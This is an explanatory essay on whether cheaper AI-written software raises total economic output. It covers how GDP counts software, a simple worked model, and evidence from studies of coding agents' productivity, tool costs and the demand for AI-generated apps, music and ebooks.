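# Does cheaper software raise total economic output? The argument and the historical evidence

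## What is being claimed, and what counts as total output

People have written most software, the instructions a computer carries out, by hand, and their pay makes up a large part of what it costs. Coding agents, AI systems that write and change code over many steps on a person's instruction, now do a growing part of that work, and image generators do a growing part of the work of making illustrations and stock photographs. When machines take over a task, the product usually gets cheaper to make. Economists have long asked whether the whole economy then produces more, or whether the people who did the task mainly lose their work.

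Some economists, including Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) in *AI and the Economy*, argue that AI can raise output and cut costs while also taking over work from people. This argument is theoretical. Testing it against evidence requires agreeing on a definition of "output" that is more precise than the everyday one.

### Total output and the measures around it

Economists measure total output as gross domestic product (GDP). The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, defines it in *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021) as the market value of the goods, services and structures that the economy produces in a given period. BEA counts only what reaches a final user, meaning a household, a government, a foreign buyer, or a firm buying something durable. If a baker uses $100 of flour to make bread that sells for $300, the bread adds $300 to GDP. The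 flour, an intermediate input, adds nothing further because its value is already in the price of the bread. In 2012, US gross output, which includes intermediate inputs, was $29.2 trillion, while GDP was $16.3 trillion.

GDP in current dollars goes up when prices go up, so statisticians divide out the price changes and call the result real output. If spending on bread rises from $300 to $330 while bread gets 10 percent dearer, real output of bread has stayed where it was. The series they divide by is a price index. One such index, FRED's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2026), comes from the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and covers the software that US firms buy or make. It stood at 87.9 in the third quarter of 2025, against 100 in 2017. Firms were then spending $766 billion a year on software, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment* (2026), and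 dividing by 0.879 turns this into about $871 billion at 2017 prices. (How well the index captures improvements in software is a problem of its own.)

When relative prices change a lot, measured growth in real output depends on which year's prices are used to add up the goods. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses a Fisher index, which is the geometric mean of growth calculated at the old prices and growth calculated at the new prices. The choice of prices makes a noticeable difference for software, because its price tends to fall.

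Labour productivity is real output per hour worked, so it can rise even when total output falls. A workshop that makes 100 chairs in 50 hours has a productivity of two chairs an hour. If the owner dismisses half the staff and the rest make 60 chairs in 25 hours, productivity rises to 2.4 chairs an hour while output falls by 40 percent.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. The method in BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the handbook page of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, goes back to the economist Robert Solow:

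TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Suppose output grows 3 percent in a year, capital 4 percent and hours 1 percent, and capital earns 40 percent of income and labour 60 percent. Capital then accounts for 1.6 points of the growth and labour for 0.6, which leaves 0.8 for TFP. This way of splitting up growth is called growth accounting. Labour productivity, or output per hour, grows 2 percent, of which 0.8 points is TFP and 1.2 points comes from capital deepening, the increase in capital per hour worked. BLS includes software in capital, so a firm that gives each employee more software is deepening its capital. TFP is a residual, so it includes the effects of better management and economies of scale as well as technology. The income shares are the right weights only if markets are competitive.

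The cost share of an input or task is the economy's spending on it divided by the value of total output. If an economy produces output worth 100,000 and spends 2,000 on software, software's cost share is 2 percent.

The two elasticities describe how people respond to a price change. The elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If buyers take 1.5 percent more of something for each percent off the price, the elasticity is 1.5, and their total spending on it rises. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or task can replace another. If software becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 5 percent more software per hour of labour, the elasticity is about 0.5. When this elasticity is below one, every input remains necessary, just as an airline with free booking software still needs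 pilots.

### How statisticians count software

Until the end of the 1990s, US statisticians treated most software as an intermediate input, like flour, and so left it out of GDP. They counted a program as investment if it came installed on a new computer, but not if it was bought separately. This inconsistency grew as businesses with personal computers began to buy more of their software on its own (St. Louis Fed, 1999). Software provides its services for longer than a year, which is the usual test for capital. The 1993 edition of the *System of National Accounts*, the international rulebook, had already classified software as an asset (van de Ven, 2022), and the United States made the change in October 1999.

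BEA's methods paper for that change, *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment*, divides software into three kinds. Packaged software is a standard product that a publisher sells or licenses to many customers. Custom software is what an outside supplier writes to one customer's specifications. Own-account software is what an organisation writes for its own use, such as a bank's internal system for approving loans, and never sells. In 1998 business and government together invested $159 billion in software, of which 26 percent was packaged, 40 percent custom and 34 percent own-account. Counting software as investment also added to measured growth, with software accounting for 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points of average annual real GDP growth over 1989–98.

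Own-account software is not sold and so has no price, so BEA values it at what it cost to produce. BEA starts with the number of programmers and systems analysts and their wages, then halves the wage bill because it assumes they spend about half their time on new or much improved programs. There is little evidence for that assumption. A study of 487 business organisations had suggested 62 percent, but BEA chose 50 because it believed the share had fallen since, and called its own figure "plausible-but-arbitrary". BEA was still halving the wages two decades later, according to its *Private Fixed Investment* (2019).

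The other half of programmers' time goes largely to maintenance, which does not count as investment. If a coding agent halves the hours a bank spends on routine software repairs, the bank's costs fall but, in principle, its software investment stays the same. GDP rises only if the bank, or the people it no longer needs for repairs, then produce more.

US firms' software investment has since grown, reaching $782 billion a year in the last quarter of 2025, according to FRED. The total including government reached $936 billion a year in early 2026, according to FRED's *All Domestic Sectors; Gross Fixed Investment, Nonresidential Software, Transactions* (2026). Packaged software has become a bigger part of software investment. According to DBnomics' *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products by Type* (2025), private investment in packaged software was $335 billion in 2024, a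 little under half of all private software investment.

Firms now rent much of the software they used to buy outright, which complicates how it is counted. The newest edition of the international rulebook is *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), which the UN Economic and Social Council adopted in June 2025. The draft of its chapter on digital products, the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, classifies licences for more than a year as assets, along with one-year licences that renew automatically. It classifies cloud services as mostly an intermediate input and AI systems as a special type of software.

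Whether an AI subscription counts directly toward GDP depends on who buys it. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that a consumer's chatbot subscription is final consumption and is counted, whereas a firm's subscription for its employees is an intermediate input and is not. The firm's subscription can raise GDP only through what the employees do with it. BEA leaves do-it-yourself projects out of GDP, so when a person uses a coding agent to write a household budgeting program, GDP includes the price of the subscription but not the value of the program.

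Since 2013 BEA has also treated artistic originals, including commercial stock photographs, as investment in the accounts, and it values them by the revenue it expects them to earn. This applies only to works used to make copies for the public, so a picture that an office worker generates for a slide does not qualify.

Spending on data centres is separate from cheaper software, although the two are easily confused in discussions of AI and growth. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that technology investment supplied about 20 percent of US GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025, after subtracting imported equipment. That output came from building things and would have appeared in GDP even if AI had not made any software cheaper, so it is not evidence for or against the claim that cheaper software raises total output.

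### Cheaper code, cheaper software, lower prices

"The cost of software" can mean at least three things: the cost of writing code, the cost of producing finished software, or the price a buyer pays. Producing finished software includes writing the code, but also working out what the program should do, designing it and testing it. The price depends on the cost of production, and also on how many copies the maker sells and how much competition there is.

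Suppose a program costs $1 million to finish, and $300,000 of that goes on writing code. If the cost of writing the code halves, the program costs $850,000, a saving of 15 percent. If the publisher sells 100,000 copies, the cost per copy drops from $10 to $8.50. A publisher with few rivals that was charging $40 a copy may keep charging that price. The saving then becomes profit, and customers have no reason to buy more.

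Software prices can also fall when code has not become cheaper to write. BEA estimated that packaged software prices fell by 10.1 percent a year over the four decades to 1998, and attributed this to publishers selling many more copies of each program as personal computers spread. Over the same period, its price index for own-account business software, which is based on pay and other input costs, rose by 4.1 percent a year. BEA assumed for that index that programmers never became more productive, which is surely too pessimistic. Evidence about any one of these costs is weak evidence about the others.

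### An economy of 1,000 workers

The same fall in the cost of software can have quite different effects on output, as a small example shows. An economy has 1,000 workers who each produce goods worth 100 a year, so total output is 100,000. Twenty of them write one program each a year, which firms buy as investment. Then the cost of software halves because one worker can now write two programs a year, and the price of a program drops from 100 to 50.

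| Case | Programs made | Value of all other output | Real output at old prices | Real output at new prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 98,000 | 100,000 | 99,000 |
| (a) Ten workers move to other jobs | 20 | 99,000 | 101,000 (+1%) | 100,000 (+1%) |
| (b) All 20 keep writing software | 40 | 98,000 | 102,000 (+2%) | 100,000 (+1%) |
| (c) Ten workers stay idle | 20 | 98,000 | 100,000 (no change) | 99,000 (no change) |

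In case (a), firms want no more software than before. Ten people can make it, and the other ten move to jobs where they are as productive as everyone else. They add 1,000 to output, which is 1 percent. The gain is 1 percent because software was 2 percent of the economy's costs and half of that became unnecessary. Even if software became free, only 20 workers would be released for other jobs.

In case (b) demand doubles when the price halves, so all 20 programmers keep their jobs and make 40 programs. The 20 extra programs add 2 percent to output if valued at the old price (2,000) and about 1 percent if valued at the new one (1,000). The gain lies between these figures, because some buyers would have paid nearly 100 for an additional program and others bought only because the price had fallen to 50. BEA's Fisher index gives about 1.5 percent. The 1,000 workers produce the same value in current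 prices as before, so the whole measured gain depends on the price index capturing the fall in price.

Case (c) starts like (a), but the ten released workers find no other work. The remaining 990 make what the economy made before, so total output is unchanged and output per worker is up by 1 percent.

The 2 percent is not far from real proportions. Carpinelli and colleagues put US investment in software and information-processing equipment together at about 4 percent of GDP. But the example is too simple in other ways. It counts programs in the year people make them and ignores what firms do with them afterwards. The true gain is larger than the table shows if the 40 programs in case (b) help the other 980 workers produce more in later years. Statisticians record the investment even if the programs sit unused. If firms had rented the software month by month, as an intermediate input, doubling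 its quantity would have added nothing to GDP until the users made more of something else.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case that cheaper software raises total output runs as follows.

1. Finished software gets cheaper, and the price to buyers comes down with it. A fall in the cost of writing code is not enough by itself.
2. People and firms use more software as a result. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, which is zero in case (a) and one in case (b).
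3. The extra use adds to production elsewhere. It may add little if other tasks hold production back, because they improve slowly and software cannot replace them. Economists call such tasks weak links.
4. Workers whom the software industry no longer needs produce something else of value.
5. The statistics record the gain.

The argument does not need every premise to hold fully. In case (a), output rises even though nobody uses more software, as long as the released workers find useful work. If demand is strong enough, few workers are released, and the result depends on whether the additional software is useful. Output could rise without the statistics showing it, but the premise about statistics still matters because most of the evidence comes from them.

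"Cheaper software raises output" and "cheaper software displaces labour" are therefore compatible claims. Displacement means that people lose work because a machine has taken over their tasks. In case (a), half the programmers are displaced in the same year that output rises by 1 percent. But cheaper software need not displace anyone. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, halving the price would raise the number of programs from 20 to about 57, and making them would take 28 programmers instead of 20.

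An outcome between (a) and (c) is also possible. Suppose the ten released programmers find jobs where they produce and earn half as much as before. Total output then rises by 0.5 percent, and each of the ten loses half their income.

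## Does automating code make finished software cheaper?

The argument starts from the premise that finished software gets cheaper. In the example of the $1 million program, halving the cost of writing code took 15 percent off the total. That figure is right only if all other costs stay the same, and they may not. More code means more to check, which could make the later stages more expensive, but agents that also test and review code could make those stages cheaper.

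Researchers rarely have data on what a program costs, but they can roughly estimate the change in cost by comparing how much developers produce before and after adopting AI tools. If a developer finishes 25 percent more software in the same hours and for the same pay, the labour cost of each piece falls by 20 percent. However, it is hard to decide what counts as finished software.

### From a line of code to a release

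Developers write lines of code and keep them in files. A developer saves a group of related changes, with a short description, as a commit, which the team can later undo. When the commits for a task are complete, the developer opens a pull request to ask colleagues to accept the changes into the main version of the program. In code review, a colleague reads the changes, asks for corrections, and then merges or rejects them. The team keeps the code and its history in a repository, usually one for each project. When the team thinks the program is ready, it packages the repository as a release, a numbered version that people can install.

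Much software development happens on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website that records each change to the code, so software is unusually easy to study. But some of the available measures of output are more informative than others. A commit, which is a saved set of changes, can correct a spelling mistake or add a payment system. Lines of code are a worse measure, because an AI agent may write forty lines where ten would do. A release comes closest to a finished product, but a bank can update its internal systems every day without ever issuing one. These records also contain hardly any trace of the work of deciding what a program should do.

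### Trials of the early tools

The first experiments tested autocomplete, which suggests the next piece of code as a developer types. In an experiment published in 2023, Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, an early autocomplete tool, finished 55.8 percent faster. In field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, access to the tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that junior developers gained most in the trials, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

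The web server was a favourable test because it was a small program written from scratch, with no old code to understand and no colleagues to satisfy. The nonprofit research group METR (2026) has run two trials on more ordinary work. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced developers picked tasks from open-source projects (whose code anyone may read and reuse) that they already worked on, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks where AI was allowed took 19 percent longer, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent.

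METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the one for the returning developers runs from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

These later figures are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR concluded that AI probably now speeds these developers up, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025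 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, supports this. It found a speed-up of 6 percent overall but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The 19 percent slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, so it is not a reliable estimate of the current effect.

Developers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Part of the gap may come from people using AI for things that were not worth doing before, such as making an interactive data display that adds little to the project. Both sets of estimates may be unreliable, since developers in the 2025 trial overestimated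 the effect of AI on their own time by about 40 percentage points.

### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

Trials of single tasks cannot show how much of a gain in coding carries through to finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through all the stages of the process. They combined public records with Microsoft's confidential data on who used Copilot and when, and distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, which spread from 2022; interactive agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which edit files and run tests while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex when it runs remotely, which carry out a whole task and then submit a pull request.

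The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer who never did, and who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. It then compared how each developer's output changed over the following 30 weeks, relative to their average in the 11 weeks before. The comparison developers came from a year earlier because many developers used AI privately by 2025, so a supposed non-user from the same year might well have been a user. Developers who were still not using AI might also have been less active in general.

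The table gives the estimates for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed. The last column, calculated from the combined multiples, shows how much labour cost per unit would fall if developers' hours stayed the same. Demirer and colleagues did not observe those hours.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined | Implied labour cost per unit |
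|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times | −94% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times | −74% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times | −64% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times | −60% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times | −33% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times | −23% |

The cost of a line of code may have fallen by more than nine-tenths while the cost of a release fell by less than a quarter. The figures for lines of code deserve little weight because agents write verbose code. But verbosity cannot explain why the gain continues to shrink from commits to releases.

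Each combined multiple is the sum of the separate effects, so 10 percent plus 20 percent gives 1.3 times the releases. The autocomplete effect comes from people who subscribed in 2022 and the agent effects from people who adopted in 2025, so the totals do not describe any one group of developers. They also give every developer equal weight, and occasional programmers gained most. For the most active quarter of developers, the three effects on commits were 21, 62 and 7 percent, a total of 90 percent, compared with 180 percent for the average developer. Since the most active people write most of the code, the total supply of software has probably grown by less than the multiples in the table.

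The figure for releases matters most here but is also the least reliable. It covers only developers who had issued a release in the weeks before adoption, about a quarter of the autocomplete group. Among the interactive tools, Claude Code's adopters issued 29 percent more releases, while the increases for GitHub's interactive agent and Codex were close to zero. Autonomous agents cannot issue releases themselves, so any extra releases must come from the people who use them.

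People often take up a new tool just as they get busy, which could make any tool appear to raise output. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying their method to two products without AI. They found no lasting effect on commits from GitHub Pro, a paid account, but a lasting effect of 23 percent from Docker, which packages programs to run on any machine. Some of that may be a real benefit of Docker. Even if all of it came from developers being busier, most of the 109 percent effect for interactive agents would remain. The developers and their matches had also followed the same trend before adoption. The estimate for autocomplete is consistent with the field experiments by Cui and colleagues, which randomly assigned access to the tool.

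The study has two larger gaps. First, it covers public repositories, so it leaves out most of the software that companies write for themselves or sell without releasing the code. Public records revealed only 24 percent of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent in November 2025, though they captured 73 percent of those people's use of it. Second, a release that contained much better software would count the same as any other. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads in app stores, where the number of new apps rose but their total use did not.

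### Why the gain shrinks

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort, such as checking, coordinating and design. If output from below grows by a factor G and human effort stays fixed, output at the next stage grows by

[θ × G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between human effort and the input a stage receives from below, and θ measures how much the stage depends on that input. With θ at 0.75, a 1 percent rise in the input raises the stage's output by about 0.75 percent. The model was fitted to the autocomplete results because autocomplete helps only with writing code, and the best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25.

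An elasticity of 0.25 is low, so extra code can do little to replace human effort. If autocomplete makes a developer write 3.28 times as many lines, the formula with σ = 0.25 (and so ρ = −3) predicts 1.54 times as many files (1.51 measured). Applied again at each later stage, it predicts 1.30 times the commits (1.36 measured), 1.19 times the pull requests (1.11 measured), 1.13 times the repositories (1.14 measured) and 1.09 times the releases (1.10 measured).

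By the same formula, still more code would add little. Releases would rise by 9.4 percent with an unlimited supply of lines, compared with 9.1 percent with autocomplete. A tool that acts later in the process raises releases more. In this model, doubling the number of pull requests raises them by 25 percent, compared with about 8 percent for doubling the lines of code.

Agents also help with steps after the code is written. When Demirer and colleagues put the agents' extra lines of code into the formula, as if agents only wrote code, it predicted much smaller increases in files, commits and pull requests than they measured for interactive agents. Starting instead from the 2.5 times as many pull requests in the table, the formula gives 1.5 times the repositories and 1.28 times the releases, almost exactly what they measured. But it also implies that an unlimited supply of pull requests would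 bring only 1.32 times the releases. By this estimate, agents have already produced nearly all the gain available from making changes faster, and further gains must come from the steps between a pull request and a release.

That conclusion depends on a very simple model, which summarises five data points with two parameters that are the same at every stage. Demirer and colleagues do not claim to have identified the true production process. The model also holds human effort fixed at the later stages, whereas a developer who saves ten hours of typing can spend some of them on reviewing. The result is therefore better evidence that a bottleneck exists than of its exact size.

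### Inside companies

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) study commercial software, which the GitHub study mostly misses. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells firms an overview of their engineers' work. The data cover 300 million work events, such as commits, calendar entries and completed tasks, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them. This works if the timing is unrelated to how fast a firm would have grown anyway. They argue that the timing mostly depends on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take.

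Coding assistants, which suggest code or answer questions in a chat window, raised lines of code by 12 percent, commits by 9 percent and pull requests by 5 percent, but only the effect on commits was statistically distinguishable from zero. Agents raised the same measures by 30, 20 and 23 percent, all clearly above zero. These effects are much smaller than those for individual GitHub developers, partly because a firm counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers don't use the tool.

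Chen and Stratton measured finished output using Jira, a program in which teams list the work to be done. A team closes an "issue" once the code for it is in use, and an "epic" once a whole feature or project is complete. Both counts rose slightly after adoption, but the increases could easily be due to chance. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise in output of more than 12 percent. To check whether teams were closing larger issues rather than more of them, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. They found no change in the average predicted time.

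The hold-up was in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI changes the quality of code as well as its quantity, so reviewers have more changes to read, and each may need more work. In the $1 million program, the higher cost of checking code would offset some of the saving on writing it.

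Chen and Stratton found no sign that firms cut costs by producing the same software with fewer people. For agents, they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total employment and more than 13.8 percent in the number of engineers. If output had risen by the full 12 percent and engineering staff had shrunk by the full 13.8 percent, engineering labour per finished issue would have fallen by 23 percent. Their central estimates are much closer to no change.

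This is the best evidence so far on commercial software, and it only weakly supports the first premise. It does not refute the premise either, because a 10 percent rise in output would fit the data and would be a large gain for one technology within a year or so. Agents were also new in early 2026, and many of the firms had not used them for long.

### Is review a lasting limit?

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the number of reviewers did not keep up. By comparing developers who used the tools with colleagues who did not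 in the same months, the study attributes an increase of about 1.5 times to AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once and may or may not have come from AI. Adopting the tools clearly raised output in newer repositories, by 44 percent, but in code from before 2022 the rise was 12 percent and could have been chance. This difference matters for costs because firms spend much of their software budget on maintaining old systems.

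Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company responded largely by shifting review to AI tools. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Human reviewers also increasingly approved changes without commenting.

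Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers undo a merged change when it causes trouble, and the share of changes they undid stayed flat. If that holds up, human review was never a fixed requirement at this company, which could drop much of it. But reversals are a crude measure, because they miss faults that surface months later and code that works today but will be hard to change next year. He and colleagues take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but cannot rule out a slow one.

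*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites less reassuring data from the analytics company Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers kept their gains, but time spent on review, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. Incidents are failures in software that people are already using, and repairing them costs money. If a firm merges more changes but then spends the saved time on incidents, it has not made its software cheaper.

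There is good evidence that better models loosen the limit. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect on commits among the earliest users of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The benefit also seems to last. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that Microsoft engineers who adopted agents in January 2026 merged 24 percent more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted through the four months of data. (All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells such tools.) *Vibe Coding* reports that teams at the payments company Stripe merge over 1,300 pull requests a week that were written entirely by agents. Demirer and his co-authors expect improved AI to deal with the bottlenecks they found, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity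 — but does that translate to final outputs?*

Reading code for mistakes therefore looks like a temporary limit. It is a technical task, and agents already do much of it. All these studies use data from May 2026 or earlier, and agents have improved since then. Other work between a pull request and a release may be harder to automate. Somebody has to decide which features are worth having, find out whether customers can use them, and take responsibility when a payment system fails. This work takes time even if the code is perfect. None of the studies separates it from code review, so it is still unclear how far the cost of finished software can fall.

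### The cost of running the tools

Autocomplete cost little to run, but agents use much more computing. At the company that set out to double its output, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request grew more than tenfold, according to He and colleagues, to what works out at about $19. The calculation excludes a second coding tool that the company was paying for until February 2026, and the time people spent on review. At Meta, the heaviest user's consumption in 30 days could have cost more than $1.4 million at list prices, according to a press report cited by Murphy-Hill and colleagues.

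For most firms, the bill for AI tools is still small next to a salary. Suppose a developer costs her employer $15,000 a month and produces 21.2 pull requests in that time, so each one costs $708. If AI multiplies her output by 1.46 (the more precise form of the estimate above) and the tools cost $856 a month, each pull request costs $512, or 28 percent less.

Coding tools lower the cost of finished software less than the cost of code, because they raise the output of finished software by less for the same price. The tools add 5.7 percent to the cost of employing a developer, so her employer saves money only if she finishes over 5.7 percent more software. If she finishes 12 percent more, the most that Chen and Stratton's estimates allow, the cost of each finished piece falls by about 6 percent. If she issues 1.3 times as many releases, as the GitHub developers did, the cost of each release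 falls by 19 percent.

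## Do people use more when digital goods get cheaper?

The second premise is that people and firms use more software when its makers pass their savings on to buyers. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand.

### Elasticity and the Jevons argument

In the economy of 1,000 workers, firms bought 20 programs at 100 each, and then the price halved. If the elasticity of demand, ε, is the same at every price, halving the price multiplies the number of programs bought by 2^ε and total spending by 2^ε ÷ 2. The last column of the table is based on the earlier assumption that each programmer can now write two programs a year.

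| Elasticity of demand | Programs bought | Total spending | Programmers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 1,414 | 14 |
| 1 | 40 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 57 | 2,828 | 28 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 40 |

Before the price fell, firms spent 2,000 on software and needed 20 programmers. After the price falls, they use more software if the elasticity is above zero, but they spend more on it and need more programmers only if the elasticity is above one.

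Smaller price cuts raise use by less. A 19 percent cut, the estimated saving for GitHub developers, raises use by 37 percent if the elasticity is 1.5 and by 11 percent if it is 0.5. A 6 percent cut, the upper estimate for company teams, raises use by 10 percent and 3 percent at the same two elasticities.

People who expect AI to increase the demand for programmers often cite the economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's total coal consumption, because they would make steam power cheaper and more factories, mines and railways would use it. In software, programmers' labour corresponds to coal. Each program needs less of it, but if the elasticity of demand is above one, people want so many more programs that total labour rises.

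The second premise requires only that firms use more software when it gets cheaper, not that they spend more on it. If the price halves and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, firms use 41 percent more software, even though they spend 29 percent less on it and employ fewer programmers. The Jevons argument therefore matters more for programmers' jobs than for whether software use grows.

### More goods or more use?

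AI has made it easier to produce apps, songs, books and pictures, and the number of new ones has risen in most markets researchers have studied, but that alone does not show that people use more of them. Suppose a website sells 100 photographs a month, and artists then add thousands of AI-generated pictures. If the site still sells 100 photographs and also sells 40 AI pictures, the market has grown. If it sells 60 photographs and 40 AI pictures, the AI pictures have only replaced sales of photographs, although buyers may still gain if they like the new pictures better. If nobody buys the AI pictures, the extra production has no value to buyers.

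Most available studies cover markets where AI made a good cheaper to produce but the price to buyers barely changed. Many apps were already free, and music subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. These studies can show whether more supply leads to more use, but they do not measure the elasticity of demand. A firm whose software bill halves may respond quite differently from a listener who finds more free songs.

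### Apps

Demirer and colleagues, whose GitHub study found 1.3 times as many releases, also tracked new products in four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) and SourceForge (an older site for desktop software). They recorded when each app first appeared and, except on SourceForge, how much it was used in its first three months, measured by the number of ratings on Apple's store and downloads on the other two. They used repeated snapshots of the stores to include apps that had since disappeared, and left out apps from large companies such as Apple and Google, which often come preinstalled.

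| Store | New apps per month | Use of new apps in their first three months | Share of new apps with almost no users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 from 2023 to early 2025; about 100,000 in April 2026 | Roughly flat | Rose from 79% to 86% during 2025 |
| Google Play | 42,000 in January 2025, after years of decline; about 60,000 in 2026 | Roughly flat | Rose slightly |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023; about 13,000 in 2026 | Falling, as before | Rose from 18% to 31% during 2025 |

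"Almost no users" means fewer than 10 ratings on Apple's store, 100 downloads on Google Play or 10 downloads on Chrome. SourceForge showed no increase in new software, perhaps because its developers use AI less. The increase on Chrome began in 2024, before coding agents were common. Autocomplete may already have helped, though, because browser extensions are simple.

The supply of apps therefore grew while their total use did not. Use would have risen if the new apps had included big successes, or many small ones that added up. Demirer and colleagues also reject the possibility that people gained by switching from old apps to new ones that suited them better, because a growing share of new apps failed to find even a small audience.

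That last conclusion goes too far. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, but 21 percent of 50,000 apps is 10,500, and 14 percent of 100,000 is 14,000. Unless the share has fallen much further since 2025, more new apps now attract a small audience each month than before, even though most of the additional ones do not. Some users may well be better off with these apps. The counts also exclude improvements to existing apps, where established developers may put much of the time they save.

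The flat totals have two possible explanations, and the data cannot distinguish between them. The extra apps may be poor because their makers used AI to write the code but skipped the testing and polishing that would make people want them. Or some may be good but hard to find, because search rankings and recommendations show only a limited number of apps.

### Music

Recorded music shows an even larger gap between supply and use. In June 2026 the streaming service Deezer was detecting up to 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Yet such tracks made up only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that 85 percent of streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent in 2025. Streaming fraud typically means using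 automated accounts to play tracks and collect the royalties. If that proportion still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks is between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams.

These figures understate how much people would listen to AI music if Deezer treated it like other music. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, and it credits these measures for the low share of streams. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) announced for the company that it had excluded more than 42 million tracks from recommendations by October 2026. It was also preparing a setting to let users remove AI music from their searches. Still, Deezer has decided to delete AI tracks that nobody has streamed for six months, which suggests there are many of them.

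### Books

Books are the best case for measuring what readers gain, because researchers can test a book's text for AI writing and also see how many people read it. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) studied a sample of over 330,000 Amazon ebooks, drawn to represent the ten million released between 2020 and 2025. They ran AI-detection software on more than 50,000 of the sampled books. They measured use by the number of ratings a book had received, adjusted for how long it had been on sale.

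Amazon added about 100,000 new ebooks a month until mid-2022 and over 300,000 a month by late 2025. The share with detectable AI text rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than 60 percent during 2025. That leaves around 120,000 books a month without detectable AI text, close to the old total, so books with AI text account for nearly all of the growth.

Average quality fell. Books with AI text received about 61 percent fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month, and their star ratings were lower. Most of that gap arises because less successful authors are more likely to use AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, a little over a third of the gap remained. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025, apparently because the technology improved rather than because authors got better at using it.

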